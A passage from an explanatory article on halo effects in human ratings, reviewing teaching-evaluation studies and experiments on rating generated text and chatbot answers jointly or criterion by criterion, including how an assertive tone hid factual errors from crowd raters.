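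Michela also describes studies in which the outside standard is harder to dispute. Serra and McNeely (2020) added absurd questions to a teaching questionnaire, such as how likely the instructor was to own a pet tiger or to have tears with magical healing powers. A combined score on these questions correlated at 0.23 with the overall rating of the instructor. True halo can hardly explain this correlation, although students who liked an instructor may just have been more willing to play along with a joke.

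Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students to traditional lectures or to active learning, in which students work on problems during class, and compared their ratings with test scores. The active group scored higher on the tests but rated its classes lower and believed it had learned less. Michela's explanation is that students have a fixed picture of good teaching as a lecture by a confident, enthusiastic expert, and rate other qualities to fit it. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, since active learning also takes more effort. But it does show many raters misjudging their own learning in the same direction.

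### Changing the form, the time or the rater

*Procedures in employment psychology* held that the average rater would not overcome the bias "unless the scale itself aids him to do so". *Investigating Halo and Ceiling Effects in Student Evaluations of Instruction* tested how much the scale can help. At three universities, 537 students rated a filmed lecture in which the researchers had made particular teaching behaviours good or bad to match items on the form. The researchers also tried seven-point and nine-point scales instead of the usual five-point scale, in case ratings were bunching at the top for lack of room. Both the halo effect and the bunching persisted despite features of the form meant to prevent them.

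This is stronger evidence than a correlation between items, because the researchers controlled which behaviours were good. True halo cannot explain why the mark for a behaviour changes when the behaviour does not. However, the experiment tested the design of the form, and each student still rated many qualities after one lecture, so it does not show what would happen if each student rated only one.

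The position of a question seems to make a small difference. *Evidence of halo effects in student evaluations of communication instruction* (2002) reports on a survey that included two questions irrelevant to teaching. The answers to these correlated with the marks for teaching effectiveness whether the two questions came at the end or earlier, though somewhat more strongly at the end. Answering the other questions first may have reminded students of their general opinion.

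Leaving time between judgements does not remove the effect of an impression either. In another experiment, raters marked five people on a scale from strong dislike to strong like. A week later they rated the same five on 16 fairly distinct traits, including carefulness, fairness and sense of humour. The correlations between raters' liking for each person and their average trait marks for that person were 0.26, 0.32 and 0.36 for the three people about whom nobody had felt strongly, and 0.60 and 0.76 for the two who had received some extreme marks on the liking scale.

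Each correlation in this design concerns a single person, whose real qualities are the same for every rater, so differences in quality between people cannot produce it. Raters may still have known different sides of the person, and some may have given high marks to everyone. Like other comparisons between raters, the design also cannot detect shared halo. The connection between liking and trait ratings evidently survived the week's delay, but without a group that rated both on the same day, we cannot tell how much the delay weakened it.

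Ratings can correlate even when different people give them. Michela cites a study of 29 psychology instructors by Murray, Rushton and Paunonen (1990), in which colleagues rated each instructor's personality and students rated the courses. Colleagues' ratings of sociability correlated at 0.64 with the students' ratings. No one gave both kinds of rating, so a rater's wish to be consistent can't explain the correlation. It could have arisen because sociable people teach better or because both groups responded to the same charm.

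An experiment by Graves, Hoshino-Browne and Lui (2017), also in Michela's review, rules out the first of these possibilities. Students watched the same physics lecture, given by either a male or a female actor. Both male and female students rated the man's scientific knowledge and skills more highly. Splitting the questions between two groups of students would not have prevented this, since both groups would have seen who was speaking.

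Some raters, unlike the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, distort their marks on purpose. In a survey at three universities by Clayson and Haley (2011), 30% of students admitted to inflating an evaluation because the instructor gave good grades, and another 30% said they had lowered one because the tests were too hard. Marks given as a reward or punishment tend to be uniformly high or low, so they look like halo. Changing the layout of the form doesn't address this motive, so using raters with nothing to gain would be a better remedy than improving the questionnaire.

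### What psychologists recommend

Rules on blind review and conflicts of interest usually guard against dishonesty, but Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even honest people's assurances that they can judge independently deserve suspicion. Blinding removes the source of the impression, so it does not rely on the rater's self-control. For example, it kept what the Belgian lecturer said from swaying students who watched him without sound, and it keeps an author's face from swaying a marker who never sees a photograph.

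When one marker has to see everything, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman advises marking every student's answer to the first exam question before going on to the second, instead of finishing one student's paper at a time. Otherwise a brilliant first answer makes the marker more generous on the next. Kahneman's general principle is to decorrelate errors, which means arranging judgements so that a mistake in one does not carry over into the others. With Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, he extended the idea to business decisions in the mediating assessments protocol. In this protocol, a group agrees in advance on the qualities that matter, assesses each one separately, and only then makes an overall judgement.

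This is advice, and Kahneman's account of marking is one teacher's experience, not a controlled comparison. The advice is consistent with the experiments on one point, that an overall opinion can spread to other judgements, which is a reason to ask for it last. Nisbett and Wilson's questionnaire asked for it first, as does the form in the opportunity-cost example, where raters choose the better answer before they mark its accuracy.

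The advice for marking exams is harder to apply to rating assistants. A student's answers to two exam questions are separate pieces of writing, so when the teacher reaches the second answer after marking thirty other papers, the brilliant first one is out of sight and perhaps forgotten. Accuracy and helpfulness, however, are qualities of the same piece of writing, so a rater who returns to thirty answers to mark their accuracy sees each one's friendly tone again.

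## Experiments that rate each criterion separately

Two research groups had people rate the same short texts both on all criteria together and on each criterion separately, a comparison missing from the teaching studies.

### Generated sentences rated on three criteria

In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) studied programs that turn structured data, such as a restaurant's name, cuisine and price range, into a readable English sentence that expresses all of it. They took the first hundred outputs from each of three such programs, which were neural networks much simpler than the models behind today's assistants. Three crowd workers rated each output on each of three criteria. Informativeness meant that the sentence gave all the useful information in the data, and naturalness meant that a native speaker could have produced it. Quality was an overall judgement covering grammar, fluency,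 adequacy and anything else that mattered.

In joint rating, workers saw the data and the sentence and gave all three marks in one task. The researchers ran joint and separate versions with three kinds of scale. The first was a six-point Likert scale. The second was magnitude estimation, in which a reference sentence has a fixed number and workers give double that number to a sentence they judge twice as good. The third, which gave the paper its name, was a ranked form of magnitude estimation in which workers score the programs' sentences relative to one another.

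| | Six-point, joint | Six-point, separate | Magnitude, joint | Magnitude, separate | Ranked, joint | Ranked, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, naturalness and quality | 0.54 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.03 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Correlation, informativeness and quality | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Correlation, naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
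| Agreement on naturalness | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Agreement on quality | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Agreement on informativeness | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Agreement here is the intraclass correlation, which is near 0 when different workers' marks have nothing in common and 1 when they coincide.

When raters scored each criterion separately, the correlation between naturalness and quality fell to about zero on every scale. Novikova and colleagues conclude that collecting criteria separately can minimise the correlations between them. But the correlation between informativeness and quality rose on every scale, with the largest rise, from 0.00 to 0.54, on the six-point scale. Removing a halo should lower a correlation, so something other than the halo must also have changed.

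The agreement figures help to explain both results. On the joint six-point form, workers hardly agreed about quality (0.02) or naturalness (0.07), yet their marks for the two correlated at 0.54. If the agreement figures and the correlations describe the same scores, differences between the sentences that all workers noticed could produce a correlation of at most √(0.07 × 0.02), or about 0.04. Nearly all of the 0.54 must then have come from how individual workers marked. Some may have had their own halo effect, and others may have marked everything high or low, but neither can produce a correlation between different people's marks.

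Separate rating also raised agreement on quality to 0.41, so the quality ratings were now consistent enough to correlate with informativeness. By the same formula, the highest expected correlations between these two criteria are 0.57 on the six-point scale, 0.69 with magnitude estimation and 0.75 with ranking. The observed correlations were 0.54, 0.71 and 0.74. Workers asked only about quality apparently based their ratings almost entirely on how much of the information the sentence gave, although their instructions also mentioned grammar and fluency. The sentences may have differed little in fluency, since none of the scales produced a clear ranking of the three programs on naturalness.

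The correlation of −0.01 between naturalness and quality is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Separate naturalness marks on the six-point scale were so unreliable that even a perfect link would have given a correlation of only about 0.22. The ranked scale gives a better test, because a perfect link would have given 0.53 there, and the observed correlation was −0.04.

Agreement improved in eight of the nine comparisons but fell from 0.93 to 0.78 for informativeness on the six-point scale. For quality, splitting the task raised agreement more than changing the scale did. Switching the joint form from six points to ranking raised agreement only from 0.02 to 0.10, while splitting the ranked task raised it from 0.10 to 0.68.

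### What else changed when the form was split

*RankME* did not show the source data to workers who rated naturalness separately, on the grounds that it was irrelevant to that task. Workers who used the joint form did see it. The naturalness workers therefore had only one question to answer and also could not tell when a sentence had left something out. Either difference could have lowered the correlation between naturalness and quality, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. That would have required another group that rated naturalness alone with the data in view.

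Novikova and colleagues' explanation of the informativeness result makes this gap more important. They suppose that informativeness and quality stayed highly correlated because workers saw the data in both tasks. If so, what workers see matters at least as much as how many questions they answer. However, naturalness and informativeness correlated at no more than 0.15 on the joint forms, where everyone saw the data. Omissions evidently did little to lower a sentence's naturalness ratings, so hiding the data that revealed them may not have made much difference either.

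Hiding the data from raters is a form of blinding, like showing the Belgian lecturer's film without sound. It works for naturalness because a reader can judge whether a sentence sounds native without knowing what it should contain. Blinding is harder for accuracy because a fact-checker can't check an answer without also seeing its style.

The meaning of a question can also depend on the questions around it. On a joint form, a worker who has recorded missing information under informativeness may take "quality" to mean how well the sentence reads. A worker asked only about quality has nowhere else to record the omission. The six-point results fit this account, because quality correlated with naturalness on the joint form and with informativeness in the separate task. They don't prove it, since joint quality marks on the other two scales correlated with both criteria. If the account is right,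 the two forms measured different things under the same name, and we can learn little about halo from a change in the correlation.

More specific questions leave less room for such shifts. Novikova and colleagues also asked workers to tick one box if a sentence left out information and another if it added some. The programs made the two kinds of error at different rates, and their ranking differed depending on which error was counted. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, argue that a halo effect leads readers to mistake fluent text for true text. To judge factual correctness, they recommend breaking a long text into single facts that a rater can check one by one, though they note that raters cannot judge coherence from isolated facts.

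### Reviews and profiles rated on five criteria

Ito and Kashima ran a larger comparison of separate and joint ratings. They paid people on Lancers, a crowdsourcing marketplace, to write about a favourite restaurant or to describe their skills for a job application. This gave them 50 reviews and 36 profiles. Other workers rated the texts from 1 to 5 on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. For each text and criterion, they collected 100 separate ratings, plus 74 joint ratings for reviews and 100 for profiles. They shuffled the order of the criteria on the joint form.

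Mean ratings were nearly the same whether workers rated the criteria separately or jointly. Averaged over criteria, reviews got 3.643 separately and 3.638 jointly, and profiles got 3.428 and 3.452. But each worker's marks for the same text varied less across criteria in joint rating, where the variance was 0.338 for reviews and 0.404 for profiles, compared with 0.538 and 0.558 in separate rating. A worker's average mark for a text varied more in joint rating, with a standard deviation of 0.905 instead of 0.850 for reviews and 0.957 instead of 0.900 for profiles. So when all the criteria were on one form, workers tended to rate a text high or low overall and to distinguish less between its qualities. Ito and Kashima take this as confirmation of a halo error.

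Workers may have kept to the middle of the scale on the joint form, which could explain part of the fall in variance across criteria. If they had compressed every mark by the same factor, the variance across texts should have fallen by the same proportion. From the figures given earlier, the variance across texts fell by 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles, while the variance across criteria fell by 37% and 28%. Uniform compression therefore does not explain the whole fall in variance across criteria.

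Day-to-day changes in how strictly people rated might account for the rest. Ito and Kashima published each separate task on a different day to stop one judgement from influencing the next. A worker who was strict on Monday and generous on Tuesday would give different marks for coherence and readability to a text that was equally good on both. On the joint form, the worker gives all five marks in the same mood. Day-to-day drift with a standard deviation of a little under half a point could produce the entire difference in variance for either kind of text.

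Drift on that scale is plausible. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study of recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating when asked again, even after a short interval. Some of the drift might reflect halo, as when a worker likes a review better on one day and gives it higher marks on every criterion. But a worker who is stricter with all reviews on a given day has the same effect on the variance, and that is not halo. Ito and Kashima could have measured the drift by asking some workers to rate the same criterion twice, on different days.

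The comparison also involves different sets of people. Everyone who filled in the joint form gave five marks per text, so all of them contribute to the joint variance. In separate rating, only workers who returned to rate the same text on another criterion can contribute. For reviews, 169 of the 549 workers did separate tasks for different criteria, and for profiles 178 of 589 did. Returning workers may be more careful than others. They may also remember their first opinion of a text, which would make their marks more alike and the measured effect of splitting too small.

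Many workers rated both ways, 137 for reviews and 262 for profiles, so the order of the tasks matters, but Ito and Kashima describe it inconsistently. They first say they published the joint tasks after all the separate ones, so that nobody would start a separate task having already seen the full list of criteria. Later in the same passage, they say the separate tasks came after the joint ones. If the joint tasks came last, practice and familiarity with the texts could have affected the joint marks. If they came first, workers could have brought impressions from the joint form into the separate tasks. Randomly assigning each worker to one version would have avoided both problems.

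### Correcting joint ratings with a model

Ito and Kashima treat their separate ratings as unbiased. This assumption matters most when they try to estimate the texts' quality from joint ratings and judge those estimates against the separate ratings.

They start with a model that has no impressions. It predicts the mark that a worker gives a text on a criterion as a sum of four terms:

expected mark = text's general quality + text's difference on this criterion + worker's generosity + criterion's usual level

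Actual marks scatter around this value. The amount of scatter depends on the text and the worker, and can be different for each criterion.

The next step adds the worker's impression of each text. The model replaces the sum of the text's general quality and the worker's generosity with a new number for each pair of worker and text. This number is drawn from a normal distribution centred on the old sum, with a variance of 1, so a worker may like a text more than its quality and the worker's usual generosity would predict. Suppose a worker of average generosity gives one review five 5s, while others give it 3s. The original model has no term for this liking, so it treats the marks as five separate pieces of evidence that the review is good. With the new term, a single favourable impression can explain all five marks, so they raise the estimate of the review's quality much less.

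Their last change makes the scatter the same for all criteria, because a worker filling in a joint form considers the criteria together. The full model contains both changes.

To fit each version, the researchers sampled five to ten of the workers who had rated every text on the joint form, and searched for the most probable values of all the unknown terms. They repeated this 20 times with new samples and starting values. They then compared the estimated ranking of the texts with the ranking by the average of 100 separate ratings.

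In the earlier results, the full model did better on the reviews' general quality, but on single criteria most of the benefit comes from the impression term. That term alone improved the estimates for reviews in 26 of 30 comparisons (five criteria at six panel sizes), and adding the common scatter reduced this to 21. With seven workers, the full model raised the correlation for general quality from 0.64 to 0.72 but did worse than the original model on all five criteria. For profiles, the impression term alone helped in 17 of 30 comparisons and the full model in only 10. The full model therefore seems better at ranking texts by general merit than at recovering their particular strengths and weaknesses, which are usually what a developer who separates criteria wants to know.

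These correlations are also unstable. For reviews, the original model reached 0.64 with seven workers but only 0.31 with ten, although more workers should normally give a better estimate. The samples came from a pool of 19 workers for reviews and 23 for profiles. Since 19 and 23 were also the numbers of workers who had rated every text in both ways, they were probably the same people. If so, about a fifth of the ratings in the standard came from the pool that supplied the joint ratings, which would inflate the correlations for every version of the model. Ito and Kashima do not report how well a simple average of the joint ratings would have done, so we can't tell whether the modelling improved on it.

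### The price of separate tasks

Ito and Kashima priced their review tasks at $0.02 for a separate mark and $0.05 for a joint form. All the tasks they published came to $500 for the separate version and $250 for the joint one, before any fees.

The cost difference would probably be wider for long answers, because a worker has to read the text before giving even one mark, and separate rating pays for that reading five times. Ito and Kashima's prices are equivalent to paying 1.25 cents for reading a text and 0.75 cents for each mark. If a text took ten times as long to read and the marks cost the same, the joint form would cost about 16 cents and five separate tasks about 66, or four times as much. This is only an illustration, because the researchers did not base their prices on working time. It also leaves out fact-checking, which may take far longer than reading, but only the person rating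 accuracy has to do it, so separate rating need not multiply that expense.

### Replications and newer tests

No one seems to have published a repeat of either comparison with answers from a current assistant. Some later studies come close, and the ReproHum reproducibility project has produced something similar almost by accident, because it asks teams to repeat published human evaluations on a single criterion even when the original raters judged several.

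Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated part of a 2020 evaluation in which raters ranked three explanations of a fact-checker's verdict, one written by a person and two by models. The original raters ranked the explanations overall and on coverage of the important points, redundancy and contradictions. Loakman and Lin asked only about coverage and removed every mention of the other criteria from the instructions. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa allows for chance, was 0.35 among their three raters and 0.27 in the original data for the same 40 claims. On average, both groups ranked the human explanation first and the same model second.

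This fits the idea that separate rating improves agreement, but the raters also changed, from colleagues of the original researchers to three doctoral students with experience in fact-checking. With so few raters, one person can easily move agreement by 0.08. The unchanged order of the models is also weak evidence that the other questions had no influence, because a model that covers more points may be better on the other criteria too.

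Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, tested RankME's ranked magnitude estimation on chatbot replies from three neural models trained on Reddit discussions. Forty workers per scale rated replies in 50 conversations for readability and coherence, but the experiment had no separate-rating condition. The correlation between the two criteria was 0.10 on a six-point scale and 0.79 with ranked magnitude estimation. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that workers anchored on the value of 100 they had been given for a reference reply. In Novikova and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, ranking had given the lowest joint correlation between naturalness and quality. A researcher who splits a form and changes its scale at the same time therefore can't attribute the result to the split.

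More recent work on dialogue has found strong correlations between criteria but has not tested whether rating each criterion separately reduces them. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) had outsiders read and rate conversations in which a system recommends products or films. For films, the ratings on different criteria mostly reflected a single impression of general quality, which the researchers call a pronounced halo effect. They averaged the annotators' ratings for each conversation before calculating the correlations, so much of any individual halo should have cancelled out. The remaining correlations could come from a halo that the annotators shared, or from good systems really being better on most criteria. The researchers suggest combining the highly correlated criteria to simplify evaluation. This would save money in either case,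 but if the annotators shared a halo, the combined score would hide real differences that they had failed to notice.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, studied answers closer to those of today's assistants. They had GPT-4 write answers with deliberate errors and asked people to compare pairs of them for accuracy, helpfulness and language. They told people to judge each criterion independently but put all three questions on one form. Crowd workers' accuracy choices gave short correct answers a score of 963 and short answers with several major errors 955. On the study's chess-style rating scale, this gap means that workers would prefer the correct answer about 51% of the time. A separate question about accuracy was clearly not enough to get reliable accuracy judgements from these workers, though experts did better. Wu and Aji compared separate with combined questions only for GPT-4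 as a rater, so we do not know whether a separate accuracy task would have helped the human raters.

### Why a lower correlation may not mean better ratings

A correlation can fall because raters have become less accurate, as in the earlier example of a form that confused them. *RankME* offers some evidence that this does not explain its own results. Confusion would have reduced agreement between raters, but raters agreed more on naturalness and quality as the correlation between the two fell. There is no similar evidence for Ito and Kashima's rise in variance, which day-to-day drift would produce without making any single mark more accurate.

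Closer agreement between raters also doesn't mean that their ratings are accurate. *Joint Multi-Dimensional Model for Global and Time-Series Annotations* (2020) describes an experiment with images whose brightness and saturation the researchers controlled, so they could check their estimates against the true values. People see strongly saturated colours as brighter even when the brightness is the same, so viewers asked only about brightness would still see the saturated image as brighter. Estimating the two qualities together had benefits, but estimating them independently worked better for brightness.

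More refined measures of halo still need such a standard. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines the correlation that remains between a rater's marks for different traits of an essay after a statistical model accounts for the quality of the writing. For the same trained human raters, this correlation ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the researchers fitted the statistical model to human marks alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when they included marks from language models. The human marks were identical in both analyses, so a difference of this size between two studies does not necessarily mean that one group of raters had more halo.

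Novikova and colleagues' sentences could be used to test directly how accurate the informativeness marks are, because the source data list what each sentence should contain. They point out that a program can approximate the amount of missing information. Comparing that estimate with the marks workers gave when rating the criteria together and when rating them separately would show which marks were more accurate, but they report only how the marks correlated and how well workers agreed.

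## Experiments on ratings of chatbot answers

Researchers can test whether an answer's tone affects ratings of its accuracy by changing the tone, much as Nisbett and Wilson changed the teacher's manner. They also have to check the facts themselves, because an answer written in a different tone may contain different mistakes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) did both with chatbots from 2023.

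The raters were paid workers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies. Some gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Others marked each of ten possible errors, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer, as present or absent. Nobody could do both tasks. The answers summarised news articles, described products or explained how to do something. Most came from four models (Falcon 40B, MPT 30B and two versions of Cohere's Command), and people wrote the rest.

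Hosking and colleagues used the errors one group marked to predict the overall scores the other group gave. A refusal lowered the predicted score by 0.95 points, but a factual error by only 0.35. They conclude that a single overall score under-represents factuality. The smaller penalty may reflect factual errors that the people giving overall scores didn't notice, rather than a lack of concern for facts.

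### Answers to the wrong prompt

To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed an answer next to one that the same model had written for a different prompt. For example, a worker might see a news article followed by a summary of a different article. The answer written for the wrong prompt got the lower overall score in over 97% of cases.

Misplaced answers also deserve a bad mark for relevance. But they should contain factual errors and contradict themselves about as often as the model's other answers, because neither problem depends on the prompt. Under the explicit instructions, workers should mark down correct but irrelevant information only for relevance. Workers nevertheless marked misplaced answers more often for factual errors and self-contradiction. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers quickly formed a low opinion of these answers and then expected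 to find errors in them.

Another possible explanation for the factuality marks is that a summary is hard to confirm without the article on the screen, and a description of a kettle under a toaster's specification seems to contain false claims about the toaster. This explanation works less well for self-contradiction, which a reader can find without looking at the prompt. However, some workers may have confused self-contradiction with contradicting the request, which was a separate item on the same list.

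Ratings for repetition, refusal and formatting did not get worse, so a bad impression did not affect the ratings on every criterion. Repetition and refusal are easy to see, which fits Cooper's finding that raters show the least halo effect on concrete criteria.

The workers who looked for errors gave their own overall score at the end of the form, as psychologists recommend. If Hosking and colleagues are right about the misplaced answers, this order was not enough to prevent a halo effect, because people form an overall opinion while they read, even before anyone asks for it.

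### Assertive and cautious answers

For their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers by adding an instruction that raters could not see. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model did not know the topic. A third was to use simple words, and a fourth was to use complex, technical language. Some answers had no added instruction. The same four models and Llama 2 13B Chat wrote 1,500 answers in total.

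As before, one group of workers gave overall scores and another marked errors. A third group rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. The researchers themselves marked errors in 300 of the answers to estimate the true error rates. The error rates below leave out refusals. Judging from the percentages, the researchers' rates in each row are based on between 48 and 60 answers, and the workers' rates on nearly all the answers in that row.

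| Added instruction | Rated assertiveness | Overall score | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.83 | 2.95 | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| None | 3.58 | 3.75 | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Assertive | 3.73 | 3.84 | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |
| Simple language | 3.12 | 3.25 | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 |
| Complex language | 3.77 | 3.86 | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 |

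Crowd workers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers whatever the tone, and less than a quarter as many in every row except the cautious one. In the first three rows, the crowd marked the fewest errors in assertive answers and the most in cautious ones. The researchers found the reverse, so a developer who relied on the crowd to choose among the three would have picked the least accurate.

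The gap of 22.3 percentage points overstates the effect of tone, because the assertive answers contained more errors to miss. A better baseline is the answers with no added instruction, where crowd workers marked errors at 21% of the researchers' rate. At that ratio, they would have marked errors in 5.2% of assertive answers and 2.6% of cautious ones. They actually marked 2.2% and 7.1%, so they were too lenient with assertive answers and relatively harsh on cautious ones.

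Tone seems to have affected other marks as well. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive answers, but the crowd marked it in only 1.2%. For answers written with no added instruction, the researchers found it in 5.1% and the crowd in 3.2%. A reader might reasonably take a confident tone as a sign that the writer knows the facts, but not as a sign that the text avoids repetition, so this result looks more like the effect of a generally favourable impression.

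These results are based on only a few dozen errors. The researchers' figures correspond to 14 out of 57 answers for assertive answers and 6 out of 48 for cautious ones. By a rough calculation, chance could change the difference between two gaps by about 15 points in either direction. The gaps for assertive and cautious answers differ by 16.9 points, just outside that range. The gap for assertive answers is only 6.2 points larger than the gap for answers with no added instruction, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

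In the last two rows of the table, assertiveness alone did not predict how many errors crowd workers missed. Answers in complex language sounded as assertive as those written with the assertive instruction, yet workers missed fewer errors in them. Answers in simple language sounded less assertive, and workers missed more errors in them. Small numbers may explain this too.

The instructions also changed what the answers said. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe when told to be assertive, but when told to be cautious it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' own marks allow for these differences only if tone did not affect the researchers. They knew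 what they expected to find and could often have guessed from an answer's wording which instruction the model had been given, so they may have searched the assertive answers harder for errors. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased.

### Why workers missed so many errors

Workers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the job paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, so workers typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. That is enough time to read two answers and go through the list of errors, but not to look much up. Most workers probably judged accuracy by how the answer sounded, much as Dion's students judged people from photographs alone.

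The way the researchers combined the marks may have hidden further errors. In the earlier experiment, four workers marked each answer and the majority decided, with a tie counting as half an error. The main experiment used a similar procedure. Suppose each worker has a 30% chance of noticing a particular error, independently of the others. At least one of the four then notices it 76% of the time, but the combined mark registers it only 22% of the time on average. Investigating every answer that even one rater has marked may therefore be a better way to find errors, though it would produce more false alarms.

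Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-motivated raters, or carefully combining ratings from several people. Training could help if it gets raters to look things up. Averaging ratings from more untrained people would do little to correct for a tone that impresses nearly all of them.

### Keeping the raters apart

The workers who marked errors did not rate assertiveness, could not see anyone else's scores, and had not yet given an overall score when they went through the list. Tone still seems to have affected their factuality marks. This influence must have come from the text itself, because the workers had not yet answered any other question about tone or general quality. Taking the majority judgment of four workers also cancels much of what is peculiar to one person, which suggests that the workers shared the impression. This is the shared halo from the earlier calculations,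 and having different people rate each criterion does not remove it.

Each worker checked an answer for the whole list of errors, so the separation was incomplete. Someone who had found no inconsistency may have been less inclined to look for a factual mistake. The experiment therefore didn't measure how much tone would have influenced a worker who marked only factuality. Measuring that would require varying the tone and splitting the form in the same experiment, with some raters judging only the facts of assertive and cautious answers and others judging everything. Workers who judged only the facts might check them more carefully, but they would still read the same assertive sentences.

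Overall scores and assertiveness ratings also came from separate groups of raters, so a halo effect within individual raters cannot explain their correlation of 0.68. An assertive tone may have raised the overall scores, or better answers may be more assertive. The correlation is also harder to interpret because the form asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and good answers tend to be persuasive.

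Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same overall score. They see this as evidence that such training increases assertiveness more than quality, but call it preliminary because the two models also differ in many other ways.

### Overall scores after a checklist

The workers who looked for errors also gave an overall score. Hosking and colleagues call these scores "biased" and compare them with "unbiased" scores from people who had never seen the list of error types. For almost every type of error, the biased scores correlated more strongly with the error marks. The researchers interpret this as priming, meaning that the list drew workers' attention to these errors and so changed their overall judgement.

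Some of the difference would probably have appeared even if the list had no such influence. The same people gave the biased scores and the error marks, so anything peculiar to one worker affected both. A worker who wrongly believed an answer was false would mark a factual error and give a low score. The unbiased scores came from other people, who would not share that mistake. To isolate the effect of the list, the researchers could have correlated each worker's overall score with a different worker's error marks.

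If the list did change workers' judgement, it didn't necessarily make that judgement worse. A person who has just looked for factual errors knows more about the answer than one who has only read it. Kahneman's protocol for business decisions also puts the overall judgement last. But the list consists only of faults, so a worker who has just searched for ten kinds of error may give too little weight to whether the answer was interesting or useful.

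People who had not seen the list scored Falcon at 3.79 and MPT at 3.76, while those who had used it scored them at 3.66 and 3.77. The workers had marked 8.1% of Falcon's answers as inconsistent with the request and 6.9% as irrelevant, compared with 3.1% and 2.2% of MPT's. The differences in score are small, but they are what one would expect if the list made workers notice such faults. The list did not simply make workers harsher, because in the experiment with hidden instructions all five models scored slightly higher with it than without it.

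Whether this is contamination depends on what the score is for. A developer who wants to predict how much users will like an answer should ask people who have not seen a list, since users don't have one. The list may help if the developer wants a considered judgement of quality. If the scores given after the list also correlated more strongly with the researchers' own error marks, the list probably improved workers' judgement, but Hosking and colleagues do not report this comparison.

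### Does it help to ask about accuracy?

Wu and Aji varied the errors in the answers rather than the tone. They used GPT-4 to write twelve versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, six about 100 words long and six about 50. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors, and others had spelling or grammar mistakes. One answer with major errors recommended dealing with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

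Crowd workers, experts and GPT-4 compared the versions in pairs, once with a single question about which answer was better and once with the three questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. GPT-4 answered those three both in a single prompt and in separate prompts. A revealing comparison is between the short correct answers and the long ones with about three minor factual errors. The published ratings imply that the judges would choose the short correct answer this often, counting a tie as half:

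| Judge | One overall question | Accuracy, alongside other questions | Accuracy, in its own prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 41% | 40% | not tested |
| Experts | 51% | 49% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 63% | 72% |

When asked specifically about accuracy, the crowd workers still rated every long version above every short one, whatever errors it contained. Length should not affect a judgement of accuracy, so this looks like a halo effect. Workers may also have read too little of the answers to judge anything but their length. The form required them to spend only 20 seconds on each pair, and their ratings of the twelve versions were close together.

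The experts chose the short correct answer more often than the crowd did, but only about half the time, and asking about accuracy did not help them either. They did notice serious errors. Their ratings on the overall question imply that they would choose the short correct answer over a long one with major errors 69% of the time, compared with 42% for the crowd. The experts' figures are rough because they come from only 200 comparisons.

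Most of GPT-4's improvement came from asking it about accuracy at all, which raised how often it chose the correct answer from 35% to 63%. Giving accuracy its own prompt added another 9 points. When GPT-4 judged all three criteria together, it rated long answers with one minor factual error as more accurate than short correct ones. It reversed that order when it judged accuracy alone. Wu and Aji suspect that the criteria influenced one another in the combined prompt, even though it told GPT-4 to judge them independently.

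### Changing the style without changing the facts

Changing an answer's tone without changing its content is harder than it seems. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how a claim's certainty can change when a language model rewrites it. "This drug may reduce pain" can be true when "this drug reduces pain" is not, so a rater may be right to give the two claims different scores for accuracy.

The same problem affects *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), which had seven language models score hedged and confident versions of interview answers. All seven scored the hedged versions lower, by an average of 0.41 to 1.30 points. In one pair, the hedged answer says that programmers use Big-O notation to analyse "mainly" the worst-case efficiency of algorithms, and the confident one omits the word. Programmers also use the notation for average cases, so the hedged answer is slightly more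 accurate.

Warmth is also hard to separate from other qualities. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a chatbot talked to people in a warm or a neutral style. The warm answers were no longer than the neutral ones, but they were easier to read, so a difference in people's reactions could come from either warmth or readability. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied both the warmth and the competence of a chatbot. Raising its competence from the lowest level to the middle one increased ratings of its warmth by 1.1 points, nearly two thirds of the increase produced by raising its warmth from the lowest level to the middle one. Some of this may be a halo effect, but people may also have good reason to see a chatbot that solves their problem as kinder.

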